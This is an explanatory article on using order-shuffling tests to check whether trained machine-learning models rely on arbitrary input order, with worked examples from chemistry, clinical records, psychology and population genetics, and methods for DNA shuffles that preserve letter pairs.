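# Shuffling the input to test whether a trained model relies on arbitrary order

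## What does shuffling a model's input test?

An order-shuffling test checks whether a trained machine-learning model bases its predictions on the order in which its input lists things, rather than on the things themselves. The chemistry benchmark USPTO-50k, where a model must work backwards from a product molecule to the ingredients that made it, shows why this check is needed. Somnath, Bunne and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning Graph Models for Retrosynthesis Prediction* that in about 75% of the benchmark's 50,000 reactions, the product atom numbered 1 was part of the change the model had to predict. A model could therefore score well by picking atom 1, but a chemist planning a new synthesis wouldn't have this numbering to give it.

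Suppose an analyst randomly renumbers the atoms in every molecule and runs the same model again. The model should give the same answers if it learned chemistry, but its answers should change if it learned to pick atom 1. This renumbering is an *order shuffle*, which randomly rearranges the *elements* within each input without changing their values or the correct answer (the *label*). Elements are the units of an input that an analyst can move, such as atoms, genes, DNA letters, time windows or the answer options of an exam question.

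The same shuffle can be read differently depending on where the order came from. Atom numbering is an *arbitrary order*, set by convention or file layout, and the task should not use it. The sequence of a protein or the course of a heart rate over a night is a *meaningful order*, because it is part of what the instrument measured. Users want a model to ignore an arbitrary order, but a model that ignores a meaningful one may miss much of the *signal of interest*, the information they intend it to base its predictions on.

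### Shortcuts and held-out data

The atom numbering is an example of a shortcut. *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) defines the term with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A feature carries information about the target when an open path connects the two, and it is a *shortcut* if at least one such path does not hold across the settings where people train and use the model. The paper's example is a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from the chest X-rays of four hospitals. The number of ribs is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Lung opacity is a sound feature because the infection clouds the lungs in any hospital's patients. A hospital's watermark on the image is a shortcut because some of the four hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, so the watermark predicts the diagnosis at those four but is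 of little use at a fifth hospital with a different watermark or none.

With enough training data, a model learns to ignore the ribs but still uses both the opacity and the watermark. Bellamy and colleagues argue that only causal knowledge can tell those two apart. They admit that their scheme is informal, and they offer no measure of how well a path must hold. The scheme also depends on the planned use, so the same feature can be a shortcut in one deployment and harmless in another. The atom numbers are easy to classify as a shortcut because only the product is known in real use, and assigning the numbers requires knowing both the ingredients and the product, as *Re-evaluating Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus* (2023) points out.

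Definitions of "shortcut" vary. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the term only when a model actually relies on a spurious correlation, and treats "Clever Hans behaviour" as another name for it. Under the definition of Bellamy and colleagues, a dataset can contain a shortcut that no model uses. This second definition is more convenient for testing because knowledge of how the data came about can show that a shortcut exists, while finding out whether a particular model uses it takes an experiment on that model.

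A good score on held-out data cannot replace that experiment if the data come from the same source as the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once location no longer predicted shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by location. All three also fit any test picture from the same source, so the test score could not show which one the network had learned.

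Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test examples is normal good practice, but in a sense it makes this problem worse, because it copies every regularity of the dataset into both parts. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (Fang, Fesser and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that benchmark performance alone does not establish which inputs drive a prediction. To find out which rule a model uses, a tester needs inputs for which the candidate rules give different answers. Moving the star to another corner tests whether the model relies on location, and shuffling the order tests whether it relies on order.

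### Three operations called a permutation test

A "permutation" is a rearrangement, and researchers use "permutation test" for at least three different operations. A small fictional table shows how they differ. A nurse measures three patients' heart rates one, two and three hours after admission, and each patient's label records whether they were worse or better the next morning. Two simple models predict the label. The trend rule predicts "worse" if the third reading is higher than the first. The average rule predicts "worse" if the mean of the three readings is at least 84.

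| | Intact data | Order shuffle | Value shuffle (third hour) | Label shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 70, 85, 100: worse | 100, 70, 85: worse | 70, 85, 72: worse | 70, 85, 100: better |
| Patient B | 94, 80, 72: better | 80, 94, 72: better | 94, 80, 97: better | 94, 80, 72: worse |
| Patient C | 76, 88, 97: worse | 88, 97, 76: worse | 76, 88, 100: worse | 76, 88, 97: worse |
| Trend rule, correct | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
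| Average rule, correct | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The two rules are indistinguishable on the intact data. The order shuffle rearranges the numbers within each row, with a separate rearrangement drawn for each patient. Each patient keeps the same three readings, so the *composition* of the input (which elements it contains, and how often) does not change. After the shuffle, the trend rule gets two patients wrong, while the average rule gives the same answers as before.

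A *value shuffle* moves numbers within a column, so each patient receives another patient's third reading. This is the basis of permutation feature importance, which measures how much a model depends on a particular feature. Paschali, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Hypothesis-Driven Analysis via Permutation Testing*, swapped whole categories of measurements between adolescents to find out which categories drove the prediction of a depressive symptom. In the table, the value shuffle hurts both rules and hurts the average rule more, even though that rule doesn't use order, so a value shuffle can't replace an order shuffle.

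The *label shuffle* tests whether a score beats chance by reassigning the correct answers among the patients while leaving the inputs unchanged. An analyst repeats the reassignment many times, usually retraining the model each time, and counts how often the shuffled labels yield a score as good as the real one. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes it as a check on whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data, and pairs it with a restricted shuffle of feature values within each class. Three patients are far too few for this test, because two "worse" labels and one "better" allow only three distinct assignments. These predictions, held fixed, would therefore match a random assignment perfectly one time in three.

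A model can pass a label shuffle by exploiting a shortcut. The atom numbering in USPTO-50k predicts the answers in that dataset, so a model that uses the numbering will beat chance by a wide margin. When a paper reports "a permutation test", readers therefore need to know what was shuffled.

### Permutation invariance and the performance change

Write x for an input, π for a rearrangement of its elements, and πx for the rearranged input. A model f has *permutation invariance* if

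f(πx) = f(x)

for every input x and every rearrangement π. The average rule has this property and the trend rule does not. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, give the same definition for functions whose input is a set, and add a companion notion for models that return one output per element, such as a score for each atom. There the outputs should move along with the elements: if atom 5 becomes atom 2, its score should turn up in second place. The name for this is permutation *equivariance*.

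Invariance is all or nothing, whereas a trained model may use order a little, or only for some inputs. The usual summary is the *performance change*. Let s be the model's score on the intact test inputs, and let s₁ to sₘ be its scores after m separate shuffles of the same inputs. Then

performance change = s − (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

which is the intact score minus the mean shuffled score. A positive value means that shuffling made the model worse, provided that a higher score is better; for an error measure the sign flips. The formula has the same form as the one for feature importance in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, the documentation of a widely used Python library, where the analyst shuffles a column in place of the elements of each input. A caution given there carries over too. The result describes how much one particular model depends on what the analyst shuffled,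 and a feature that hardly matters to a bad model could be very important to a good one.

The heart-rate table is small enough to calculate the expected performance change exactly. Three different numbers have six possible orders, and in half of them the last number is higher than the first. After a random shuffle, the trend rule therefore has a 50% chance of being right about each patient, so its expected score is 0.5. With many shuffles, the performance change approaches 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the average rule, the change is zero for any number of shuffles.

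Results from single shuffles vary widely around that value. The shuffle in the table left the trend rule with one correct answer out of three, a fall of 0.67. One shuffle in eight would leave all three answers correct, which on its own would suggest that the rule ignores order. The test averages over m shuffles to avoid this mistake. Real test sets are larger, so their scores vary less between shuffles, but predictions that shuffling spoils can be offset by others that it happens to correct, leaving the score unchanged even when many predictions change. The *change rate* measures these changes directly, as the share of individual predictions that differ after shuffling.

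A performance change of 0.5 after shuffling is reassuring when the inputs are hourly heart rates, because a model can sensibly respond to a rising pulse. But if the same numbers were the sizes of three lesions, listed in whatever order the scanner's software saved them, the same change would show that the model relies on an arbitrary order and is therefore useless.

### Which models can use order

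Some models cannot use order whatever their training data contain, so we know before testing them that shuffling won't change their output. The simplest process each element separately and then add up or average the results, which gives the same answer in any order. Zaheer and colleagues proved that when the elements come from a countable collection, a function is permutation invariant if and only if it has the form ρ(Σφ(x)), where φ transforms each element, Σ sums over the elements and ρ turns the sum into an output. In the average rule, φ leaves each reading as it is and ρ checks whether the total reaches 252. According to the survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), functions of this form can also approximate any continuous invariant function as closely as one likes for sets of a fixed size with continuous values.

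For such a model, shuffling the order checks the code. If performance changes by an amount clearly different from zero, position is affecting the output, for example because someone stored each element's index among its attributes.

Most common architectures can use order. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) describes which changes to the input each standard building block ignores. Graph networks, which treat an input as nodes joined by edges, ignore a renumbering of the nodes. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every input slot, so it ignores none of these changes. Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the input, ignore shifts in space, and recurrent layers, which take in one element at a time and update an internal state, ignore shifts in time. Ignoring a shift is much weaker than ignoring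 a shuffle. A filter that has learned a short DNA pattern will still detect it if it moves along the sequence, but a shuffle breaks the pattern up.

Convolutional networks can often use absolute position as well. They commonly add a border of zeros, called padding, around an image. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) showed that this padding leads them to encode where things are, and that they don't do so without it. Geirhos and colleagues remark in a footnote that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut in the stars-and-moons pictures, but that is too strong as a general statement.

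Recurrent networks are sensitive to the order of their inputs even when that order carries no information. *Order Matters* (2015) reports that some orderings may give better performance than others even when the elements have no natural order. Zaheer and colleagues compared two kinds of recurrent network with their summing design on the task of adding up a list of digits, where order doesn't affect the answer. All the models were trained on lists of at most ten digits, and the summing design generalised much better to lists of up to a hundred.

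Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, need more care. Their central operation, self-attention, compares every element with every other and replaces each one by a weighted average of them all, with weights that depend on how well the contents match. Nothing in that calculation refers to position. If P is a matrix that reorders the rows of an input X, the match scores come out with their rows and columns reordered in the same way, the two reorderings cancel inside the weighted average, and the result is the old output in the new order:

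SelfAttention(PX) = P · SelfAttention(X)

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the proof for a single layer, and *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends it by induction to a stack of layers. Averaging the final outputs makes the model permutation invariant. Because the meaning of text depends on word order, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, adds a *position code* to each element, a vector of sine and cosine values computed from its place in the sequence. A transformer with position codes can use the order of its input, whether that order is meaningful or arbitrary.

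Many language models can detect the order of their input even without position codes, because they use causal attention, in which each element draws only on itself and the elements before it. The proofs that transformers without position codes ignore order assume that attention weights depend on content alone, but in causal attention they also depend on which elements come first. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found that causal models without position codes were competitive with standard ones. They conjecture that such a model can infer how many predecessors an element has, and so its approximate position. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, trained small models of this type on tasks that are impossible without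 order, such as writing a string of digits backwards, mostly with more than 90% accuracy. Elements close together in the sequence had similar internal vectors, which would let later layers reconstruct position. This pattern appeared after a single layer of attention, even in untrained networks. A shuffle test is therefore still needed to find out whether a causal transformer without position codes relies on order.

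## When is a fall in the score bad news, and when is an unchanged score?

A fall in the score is bad news if the order is arbitrary. If the order is meaningful and the task needs it, users should expect the score to fall, and an unchanged score is bad news.

Testers of language models make the same distinction for other edits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a testing method called CheckList, describes *invariance tests*, where an edit such as replacing one place name with another should not change the prediction, and *directional expectation tests*, where the prediction should change in a specified way. Shuffling a meaningful order is a looser test than a directional one, because nobody can say what the right answer would be for a patient whose heart rates came in a random order. The tester can only expect the model to do worse.

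Testing for invariance alone can miss a model that ignores its input. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* (Jung and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a language model that has memorised the answer to a mathematical word problem. The model passes a test that adds a redundant clause, and only an edit that should change the answer, such as reversing a comparison, exposes the memorisation. In the paper's evaluation, though, such edits added little to the detection of wrong answers.

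For order shuffling there are four combinations:

| Order | Score after shuffling | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Falls | Warning: the model relies on the layout | The shuffled inputs are unlike the training data (out-of-distribution); the order carried real information after all |
| Arbitrary | Unchanged | Good news: no sign that the score depends on the layout | The model's design rules out any reaction; changed predictions cancel out; the model is only guessing |
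| Meaningful and needed | Falls | As expected: the model uses the order | The model uses a shortcut within the order; the shuffled inputs are out-of-distribution |
| Meaningful and needed | Unchanged | Warning: the model works from composition alone | Changed predictions cancel out; the task did not need the order after all |

A "pass" in this table is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model can also pass by relying on an artifact of how the data were recorded. Suppose the heart monitors at one hospital write a test pulse into the first minute of every recording, and this hospital treats the sickest patients. A model that relies on the pulse will do worse after shuffling, just like a model that has learned how heart rates change overnight.

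An unchanged score also earns a model little credit if the model's design guarantees it. The rows and columns of a data table are usually in an arbitrary order, and *TRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that turn tables into numerical representations, checks whether these representations stay stable when either is shuffled. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the pre-trained models TabPFNv2 and TabICL are unaffected by row order by design, but both contain components that encode each column's position. For these models, only the column shuffle tests what training has produced.

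### When the better-scoring model fails

The test can reverse a ranking of models, as this invented example shows. Each record lists ten items, and a model must pick the relevant one. The people who compiled the dataset tended to enter the relevant item first, so it stands first in 75% of records. One model always picks the first item. Another reads the content and finds the relevant item 60% of the time, wherever it stands. A third recognises the relevant item in the same 60% of records and picks the first item in the rest.

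| Model | Intact score | Score after shuffling | Picks that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first item | 75% | 10% | 90% |
| Reads content | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Reads content, otherwise picks the first | 90% | 64% | 36% |

A uniform shuffle puts the relevant item in each of the ten positions equally often, so the model that always picks the first item is right on only 10% of shuffled records. On the intact data, it scores 15 points higher than the model that uses the items' content, so anyone choosing between them by that score would pick the model that has learned nothing about the items.

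If the relevant item comes first just as often in the records the combined model can't read, the model's intact score is 60% plus three quarters of the remaining 40%, or 90%, and its shuffled score is 60% plus a tenth of that 40%, or 64%. The fall of 26 points shows that the model relies on an arbitrary order. But its shuffled score is still higher than the content reader's, so the fall isn't a good reason to discard it. The fall measures how much of the score came from the order, and the shuffled score is a rough guide to how the model would do where the order is uninformative.

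Now suppose that the ten items are a patient's symptoms, listed in the order they appeared, and that the earliest symptom is the best clue to the disease in 75% of patients at any hospital. The numbers are the same, but the model that always picks the first item is now using real evidence. Its score falls to 10% because the shuffle destroyed that evidence, so the fall isn't a fault. The content reader's unchanged 60% is now the warning, because that model ignores when each symptom began.

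### Both cases in models of human behaviour

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the same models on an order that should not matter and on one that they thought should. They fine-tuned fourteen language models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. The models predict a participant's next choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier trials. Other researchers had worried that such models exploit statistical shortcuts in the sequence of choices instead of processing the task itself.

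For each prediction, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials 50 times and measured the variance of the predicted probability of each response. A low variance means the order made little difference. This measure can be computed without the correct answers, and changes in opposite directions can't cancel out as they can in a score. But it can't show whether shuffling made the predictions better or worse.

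In an odd-one-out task, 768 participants saw three objects at a time and judged their similarity. The order of the trials should not have mattered, because the experimenters drew each set of three independently and gave no feedback. In another task, 1,295 participants chose between money sooner and more money later. This task used a *staircase*, which sets each offer according to the previous answer to find the point at which the participant is indifferent. Oh and Gobet argued that shuffling breaks the logic of the staircase, so it should affect a faithful model.

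The results matched both expectations. The fine-tuned models' variance was close to zero on the odd-one-out task, while their predictions on the staircase depended on the order. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models use sequential patterns when these are predictive and ignore order when the design makes it irrelevant.

The odd-one-out result is good evidence for part of that conclusion, although the authors plot the variances without saying how small a variance counts as none. A small variance can hide a change that matters. If a predicted probability is 0.4 after half of the shuffles and 0.6 after the other half, its variance is only 0.01, but in a two-way choice the predicted response flips. The result also comes from a single task, because most experiments in the collection have dependencies between trials. Even when the stimuli are independent, the answers may not be, since recent trials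 are more informative than early ones if a participant changes strategy halfway through.

The staircase result is harder to interpret, because it isn't obvious that the order should matter there. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, studied how to choose the next question in an adaptive experiment, and one of their examples is a questionnaire of the same kind, with questions such as whether someone would prefer a given sum today or £100 after some number of days. They assume that each answer depends only on the current question and on a fixed trait of the participant, here their patience. Write θ for the trait, q₁ to qₜ for the questions so far and a₁ to aₜ for the answers. What the history reveals about the trait is then

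p(θ | history) ∝ p(θ) × p(a₁ | θ, q₁) × … × p(aₜ | θ, qₜ)

Reordering the question-and-answer pairs only reorders the factors of a product, so the product stays the same. This holds even though each question depended on earlier answers, because the procedure chose the questions without knowing θ, so its choices add no evidence about θ beyond the answers. Foster and colleagues prove that the best way to continue the experiment is therefore the same for every order of the history. They built this into their network, which adds up a representation of each pair and so cannot use their order. In simulations, it learned more about participants' patience than the adaptive methods designed for this type of questionnaire.

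If real participants have a fixed level of patience, a good model of the staircase should ignore the order of past trials, and the sensitivity that Oh and Gobet found would be a fault. The sensitivity would be desirable if earlier offers influence how people judge later ones, because the order would then carry real information. Their experiment doesn't settle which is true. Comparing how well the models predict participants' actual choices from intact and from shuffled histories would help, but a difference in accuracy could have another cause because, as Oh and Gobet acknowledge, the procedure could never have produced a shuffled staircase.

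### Deciding in advance whether an order is arbitrary

The staircase shows that we shouldn't expect the score to fall just because the order is part of the experiment. A better starting point is how the order arose. The order is arbitrary if a different clerk, file format or software version could have produced another one from the same facts, and meaningful if changing it would mean reporting different facts.

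The data can show whether an order is predictive. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) tested this on health-monitoring records of 20 or 40 days, divided into five-day windows. It compared a model that received the windows in order with one that received them shuffled and one that ignores order by design. The ordered model did best in all five training runs, and the other two performed about equally well. This suggests that the shuffled model did worse because it lacked the order, not because of some peculiarity of shuffled inputs. When the study shuffled single days instead of five-day windows, the ordered model's advantage was 1.6 to 3 times as large.

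This comparison doesn't show whether the model should use the order. Intact numbering would also score higher than shuffled numbering in USPTO-50k, the chemistry benchmark in which atom 1 often gave away the answer, but only because of how the benchmark's numbers were assigned. The comparison is therefore most useful when the tester already considers an order meaningful and wants to check that it contains information a model could miss.

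The task also matters, because an order can be meaningful without being relevant to the question. *Moment-Video* (2026) shuffled the frames of videos and asked three models 1,000 questions about brief events. Overall accuracy fell by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. It fell on counting questions, where a model has to tell repeated events apart, but stayed stable or improved on questions that depend on whether an event is visible at all. An unchanged score on the visibility questions is no cause for concern, since one frame may be enough to answer them. The study also removed the frames that showed the decisive events, and accuracy on these questions fell in all three models, so the models did use those frames even though they didn't need them in order.

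The tester should decide what each result would mean before running the shuffle, because afterwards it is easy to take a fall as proof that the model has learned the dynamics of the data, or an unchanged score as proof that it is robust. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), a paper on testing methods for analysing brain scans, recommends describing clearly which result would confirm an expectation and which would violate it. Similarly, Jung and Chang give every edit an expected response, "must hold" or "must change", before the model answers.

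*Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) states in advance which result would count against its model. Its classifier is supposed to recognise sentences by a trajectory, which traces how their meaning shifts as the context grows. The authors worried that it might instead rely on a giveaway such as the word "that", which was common in one group of sentences. They reasoned that such a giveaway would survive shuffling, so if the classifier relied on one, a version retrained on shuffled trajectories would score about as well as the original.

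The prediction should also specify the metric. When *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) shuffled the events in patients' records, most metrics got worse, but recall, the share of actual hospitalisations that the model predicted, went up.

### Inputs with both kinds of order

Many inputs contain an arbitrary order inside a meaningful one. A hospital record, for example, lists a patient's visits by date, and each visit has a list of diagnosis codes. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Memorize and Rank* that a model predicting the next visit's diagnoses should respect the order of the visits and ignore the order of the codes within a visit. To teach the model this, they made several copies of each training record, shuffling the codes within each visit but keeping the visits in order. *OrdShap* (2025), which measures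 how much an element's position matters to a prediction, also lets users treat the codes in a visit as an unordered group.

The same division works for testing. Shuffling codes within visits should leave the predictions unchanged, but shuffling whole visits should make them worse if the course of the illness matters to the task. Shuffling all the codes of a record together would give a single number with no clear meaning, because both the harmless and the harmful rearrangements would contribute to it.

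But the order of the codes is less arbitrary than Ma and colleagues assume. They used MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two large databases of hospital records, and cite dataset documentation to support the view that this order has no rationale. According to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd*, the documentation of the diagnosis table, the codes are ranked by priority, with many caveats. For example, if a patient has sepsis, the infectious agent must come first and sepsis second. The fifth to tenth codes, however, may have no correct order. The page for the older MIMIC-III, MIMIC's *diagnoses icd*, adds that the order affects how much the hospital is paid for treatment.

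A model that scores worse after the diagnosis codes within each visit are shuffled may have learned from their order which diagnosis was the most serious, which is useful information about the patient. It may also have learned billing habits that differ between hospitals. The fall alone doesn't show which it learned, but a tester could shuffle only the codes from the fifth onwards, where there is the least reason to expect a correct order.

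In a clinical note, a doctor can describe the symptoms before or after the test results, but the sentences within each part build on one another. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026), a study of appendicitis in children, therefore swapped two large blocks of each note rather than shuffling the sentences at random, which would have made the text incoherent. The swap kept the facts the same, so a good model's accuracy should not have changed. Several language models lost accuracy, while the accuracy of the study's own system, which combines a language model with conventional machine learning, changed less.

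Reordering the evidence can also change how much of it a model sees. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) gave language models diagnostic evidence step by step and changed its order, within clinical stages where possible and across them where necessary. Between 29.0% and 52.9% of the final outcomes changed, but these figures include cases in which a model stopped early and missed some of the evidence. When the models had received identical evidence in both orders, which should support the same diagnosis, 6.2% to 20.6% of outcomes still differed, excluding one model that usually stopped too soon to compare. This smaller range is the better estimate of how much the order itself mattered.

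## What should be shuffled, and what should be left intact?

A shuffle can only show that a model relies on something the shuffle destroys. Suppose a model recognises a stretch of DNA by the seven letters GATTACA, wherever they occur. If a tester cuts each sequence into blocks of 100 letters and rearranges the blocks, most copies of the pattern survive, so the score hardly changes and the tester doesn't find out that the model relies on the pattern. Rearranging single letters breaks nearly every copy, so the score falls. But it also changes how often one letter follows another, so a model that had only learned to count pairs of adjacent letters would do worse too, and the tester couldn't distinguish the two models from the drop in score.

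Testers therefore have to decide which properties of the input a shuffle should preserve and which it should destroy. Schreiber and Schmitz's *Surrogate time series*, a review of randomisation methods from physics, describes the general approach of randomising the data while preserving certain chosen properties of the original. If a result then differs between the original and randomised data, something other than those properties must have caused the difference. An ordinary shuffle preserves only the values, which is often not enough.

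### Axis, unit and amount

Many inputs are grids, so the tester has to choose which axis to shuffle. Electroencephalography (EEG), for example, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, giving a grid of electrodes by time points. Shuffling the electrodes tests whether a model uses where each signal comes from. Shuffling the time points in the same way for every electrode keeps simultaneous readings together, so it tests whether the model uses their order over time. Shuffling time separately for each electrode also separates simultaneous readings, so a lower score could be due to losing either the order or the simultaneity.

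Whatever belongs to an element has to move with it. For example, renumbering the atoms of a molecule requires updating the list of bonds and the expected answer to use the new numbers. Otherwise, the data describe a different molecule.

The size of the pieces matters too. For example, six hourly heart rates might fall overnight: 84, 80, 76, 72, 68, 64. Rearranging two-hour blocks might give 68, 64, 84, 80, 76, 72, which keeps the fall of 4 within each block but loses the decline over the night. Shuffling inside each block might give 80, 84, 76, 72, 64, 68, which keeps the overnight decline but loses the steady fall from hour to hour. Similarly, rearranging square patches of an image keeps the texture inside each patch but breaks up larger shapes.

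Blocks damage some of the structure they are supposed to protect, because patterns can lie across their edges. With blocks of B elements, a pattern of L neighbouring elements (L no greater than B) crosses an edge with probability

(L − 1) / B

so blocks of 100 letters cut 6% of the GATTACAs, and blocks of 10 letters cut 60%.

The tester can also vary how much to shuffle. In the earlier example, the model always picks the first of ten items and is right 75% of the time on intact records. If the tester chooses k of the ten positions at random and shuffles only the items in them, the model's expected score falls in a straight line, from 75% at k = 1 through 46% at k = 5 to 10% at k = 10. For a model that needs long intact patterns, most of the drop comes with light shuffling, because displacing a random fifth of the elements in a long sequence leaves a pattern of eight neighbours untouched only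 about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). The shape of the curve is therefore a clue to what the model uses, although a partial shuffle doesn't completely remove any kind of structure.

### ConfuseNN: a graded series

In *ConfuseNN* (2025), Tran, Castellano and Gutenkunst designed a series of increasingly destructive shuffles for neural networks in population genetics. They refined the series later that year in a journal article, *Interpreting Supervised Machine Learning Inferences in Population Genomics Using Haplotype Matrix Permutations*. The networks take a matrix as input, in which each row is a *haplotype* (the DNA of one chromosome in some region) and each column is a site where the sampled chromosomes differ. An entry is 0 or 1, depending on which of two variants (*alleles*) the chromosome carries. The columns follow the order of the sites along the genome. Many networks need a fixed width,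 so preprocessing often fills the unused columns with zeros (zero padding).

Each operation in the series starts from the test data and destroys more than the one before:

| Operation | What it newly destroys | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrange whole columns | Position of the sites along the genome | Which chromosomes share which variants; allele frequencies |
| Also shuffle the entries within each column | Correlations between sites, and so the haplotypes | The frequency of each allele |
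| Shuffle all entries outside the padding | The spread of rare and common alleles | The number of 1s; the number of sites |
| Gather the 1s into a block, with the padding still distinguishable | The median allele frequency | The number of 1s; the number of sites |
| Gather the 1s so that the 0s run into the padding | The visible number of sites | The number of 1s |

The preprint describes the grouping of the 1s as a disruption of total diversity. The table uses the article's terms, which are more exact because no operation changes the number of 1s in the matrix. The trained network also stays the same throughout, so this is a *frozen test*. Tran and colleagues want to learn which biological features a network uses, so they do not shuffle the rows, whose order is arbitrary.

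They applied the series to three published networks. Rearranging the columns, the only operation in the series that simply shuffled order, had little or no effect on any of them. The later operations showed that the networks relied on quite different things, which the column shuffle alone would not have revealed.

The network disc-pg-gan distinguishes regions under positive selection from neutral ones. In positive selection, a beneficial variant spreads through a population and carries the surrounding DNA with it, so the chromosomes become more alike. Destroying positions, correlations and the spread of allele frequencies left the network's score unchanged, and gathering the 1s into a block lowered it only slightly. The network therefore did not need these features. It probably used the number of 1s, which in the test data was often far lower in selected regions than in neutral ones. Tran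 and colleagues conclude that the simulated test data were too easy, because the two classes differed so much that learning the total diversity was enough for high accuracy. The unchanged score is thus a reason to doubt that the network would do as well on real data, where selected regions may not stand out so clearly.

ImaGene classifies regions as neutral, moderately selected or strongly selected. It kept its accuracy when the columns were moved, but once the correlations between sites were removed, it classified every region as neutral. A geneticist would hope for this reliance on correlations, because haplotype structure is a standard sign of selection. The later operations add little, because the accuracy of a network that already gives the same answer for every input can't fall further. The series therefore can't show whether ImaGene also uses allele frequencies.

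When the 1s formed a block, ImaGene switched to classifying every region as strongly selected. Gathering the 1s makes most rows identical, and strong selection also leaves few distinct haplotypes, so the operation had introduced a false cue while removing another. On a test set of only strongly selected regions, this operation, the most drastic in the series, would have appeared to restore the network's accuracy.

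The remaining network estimates a population's size in three periods (N0, N1 and N2) and the times of the two changes in size. Tran and colleagues trained it ten times to check that the results were stable. Destroying positions and correlations had little effect. Shuffling all the entries, which destroys the spread of allele frequencies, made all five estimates substantially worse. Allele frequencies are a classic source of information about population history, so it is sound for the network to rely on them. The network's design may explain why destroying correlations had little effect, since its filters cover only two neighbouring columns and are unlikely to pick up long-range patterns.

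This network also relied on the boundary of the zero padding. Hiding the boundary made the estimates of N0 and N1 worse than gathering the 1s alone had, but it had no consistent effect on the accuracy scores for the other three quantities. The padding is an artifact of preprocessing, but its width shows how many sites vary in the sample, which is informative about population size. Whether the reliance is harmful depends on the data. If a laboratory discards poorly measured sites, the padding grows for reasons unrelated to the population's history.

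### Keeping short subsequences intact

For DNA, the tester often wants to destroy long patterns without changing how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. *Shuffling Biological Sequences*, by Kandel, Matias and colleagues, reports that the pair CG is unusually rare in vertebrates and that TA is rare in most organisms. Shuffling single letters makes these pairs more common, and a model might react to that change alone.

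Altschul and Erickson found an algorithm that draws a random rearrangement with exactly the same pairs, giving every possible rearrangement the same chance. Jiang, Anderson and colleagues (2008), in *uShuffle*, describe how it works:

1. Draw a node for each different letter, and one arrow for each pair of neighbouring letters in the sequence, from the first letter of the pair to the second.
2. For every node except that of the sequence's final letter, choose the arrow by which the new path will leave it for the last time. These last exits must form a tree in which every node leads to the final letter, and the algorithm draws one such tree at random.
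3. Shuffle the other arrows out of each node, and put the chosen last exit at the end of the list.
4. Start at the sequence's first letter, follow the arrows in the listed order until every arrow has been used once, and write down the letters on the way.

The sequence AACAGA has five pairs: AA, AC, CA, AG and GA. Its graph has three nodes, A, C and G, and one arrow for each pair. C and G have only one outgoing arrow each, so there is only one possible tree. The three arrows out of A can come in any of six orders. For example, taking A→A first, then A→G and then A→C gives AAGACA, which has the same five pairs in a different order. Six sequences, including the original, therefore share these pairs and endpoints, while a plain shuffle of the same letters could produce thirty sequences.

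The tree in step 2 prevents dead ends. The sequence AATAT has the arrows A→A, T→A and two copies of A→T, and it must end at T. If the path goes from A to T on its first two visits to A, it produces ATAT and gets stuck at T with A→A unused. Requiring the last exit from A to lead to T prevents this. The fixed endpoints preserve the letter counts. CAAGAC has the same five pairs as AACAGA but different endpoints, and it contains two Cs and three As instead of one C and four As.

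To preserve subsequences of k letters, the tester uses a graph in which each node is a subsequence of k − 1 letters and each arrow stands for one subsequence of k letters. Preserving longer subsequences leaves fewer possible rearrangements. With k = 3, the graph of AACAGA has only one path, so shuffling returns the original sequence and the prediction can't change. A test set full of such sequences would make any model look robust. Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) preserve all six-letter subsequences in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, so they keep track of sequences that cannot be rearranged.

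Altschul and Erickson's version found its random trees by trial and error, which could be slow. Kandel and colleagues replaced this step with a random walk, and Jiang and colleagues adopted a faster method in their program. Kandel and colleagues also describe a simpler procedure that repeatedly swaps two stretches with the same letters at both ends. For example, swapping ACA with AGA in AACAGA gives AAGACA. Each swap preserves the pair counts exactly, but it takes many swaps before every permitted sequence is about equally likely. Another common method generates new sequences from the observed pair frequencies, which preserves the counts only on average.

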